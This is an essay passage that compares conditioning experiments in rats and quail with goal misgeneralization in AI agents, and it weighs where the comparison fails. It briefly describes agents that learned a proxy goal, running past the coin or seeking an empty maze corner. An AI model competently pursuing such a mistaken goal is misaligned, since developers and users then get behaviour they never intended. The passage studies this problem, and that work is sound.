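In the usual test of the almond preference, both females are receptive, so the male loses nothing by choosing the scented one. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a maze with two pieces of cheese, one in the corner. An agent that always took the cheese in the corner might have learned to seek corners, or it might have learned to seek cheese and have a harmless preference between the two pieces. A maze with an empty corner would distinguish these possibilities. The test with the dowel that smelled of rotting flesh was a little closer to the empty-corner maze, because the trained males approached the dowel when no female was present, but they gave up no reward by doing so.

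#### The missing jacket

In *Somatosensory conditioning of sexual arousal and copulatory behavior in the male rat*, the males that had always mated in a jacket lost reward when they had to mate without it, but they had no opportunity to pursue the jacket or anything else instead. Their difficulty looks more like a partial loss of competence, or of interest, than the skilful pursuit of a wrong goal. Experimenters could test this by letting such males choose between a place where they had always received the jacket and a place with a receptive female. A male that kept going to the jacket would be a much better example of goal misgeneralization.

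#### The quail and the cloth

The quail that copulate with terrycloth are the closest fit, because they direct a complete sequence of sexual behaviour at an object rather than a female. Their persistence after females stopped appearing does not show that they would give anything up for the object, since no female was available. The males that stayed with the object while a female was present are better evidence. But *Sexual Fetishism in a Quail (Coturnix japonica) Model System* found only a fairly small disadvantage, which was slower and less efficient mating.

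Pope's objection is strongest here. If copulating with cloth is rewarding in itself, as Köksal and colleagues suggest, the male is repeating a rewarded act, like a person who eats ice cream. This is the best explanation for why he persists, and it makes it less clear that he is pursuing the wrong goal. But ordinary reinforcement can explain only his later attempts, because copulating with the cloth has not yet rewarded him when he first tries it. The first attempt must come from something he learned earlier about females or other objects.

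#### The light

An experiment with a simpler cue tests the effect of a penalty more directly. Crawford and Domjan (1993), in *Sexual approach conditioning*, trained male quail to approach a light that came on before they could see a female. They then changed the rule so that a male who approached the light lost the view. For comparison, they paired each of these males with another whose views of a female did not depend on what he did. The males that lost the view by approaching still approached as much as the others. In a second experiment, males learned to approach the light even though doing so lost them the view from the beginning.

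These males clearly kept approaching the light to their own disadvantage, although they lost only a view, and approaching a light is a much simpler behaviour than copulating with cloth. They probably kept approaching for a different reason than an AI agent would. If an agent kept training under the same rule, standard reinforcement learning would teach it to stay away from the light, because approaching would lower its score. The quail were still learning and approached anyway, which suggests that their approach depended on whether the light predicted a female, and much less on what happened when they approached.

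### Where the comparison fails

The agent in the coin game ignored the coin during testing because the researchers had already stopped training the agent. An animal keeps learning from rewards throughout its life, including during the test. If its preference lasts for years, we therefore need to explain why it didn't learn something else despite many chances to, a question that doesn't arise for a network that has stopped changing. The almond experiments do not show whether a rat's preference lasts that long, since the usual test takes only half an hour.

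A preference might last in part because animals choose some of their own experience. A male that prefers scented females learns less about unscented ones, and people can seek out partners or pictures that suit an interest they already have. People can also deliberately avoid experiences that would change what they want. Byrnes gives the example of never smoking because he does not want to become addicted. An AI agent's actions also affect what it learns from, so the difference between AI agents and animals here is partly one of degree. But in Brown and Young's experiments, each attempt used a new maze regardless of what the agent had done in the previous attempt.

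A sexual drive also has several innate triggers, whereas the agents in the coin and cheese games were rewarded for reaching a single object. Byrnes treats a jump in physiological arousal as only one of many inputs to sexual attraction. Having several triggers could make the drive more reliable, because a partner who lacks one feature still has others. This may help explain why male rats trained with almond continued to mount unscented females. Having several triggers also makes it harder to tell when an animal's target has diverged from its reward. Terrycloth does not move or respond like a female, but a male quail can mount it, so it may satisfy part of his drive, whereas an agent that goes to the empty corner of a maze gets no reward.

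Developers can also choose what an AI trains on, an advantage over natural selection that Alexander and Pope both mention. Natural selection could change innate rewards over generations, but it could not control what any individual encountered. Developers have less control once an agent is learning outside the laboratory, and they may not realise in time which shortcut they need to rule out.

The conditioning experiments resemble AI training more than natural selection does in that the experimenters decided how often the almond scent would accompany a receptive female. But they designed the experiments to teach males to prefer the scent, so the males that did had learned what was intended, unlike the agent that ran past the coin.
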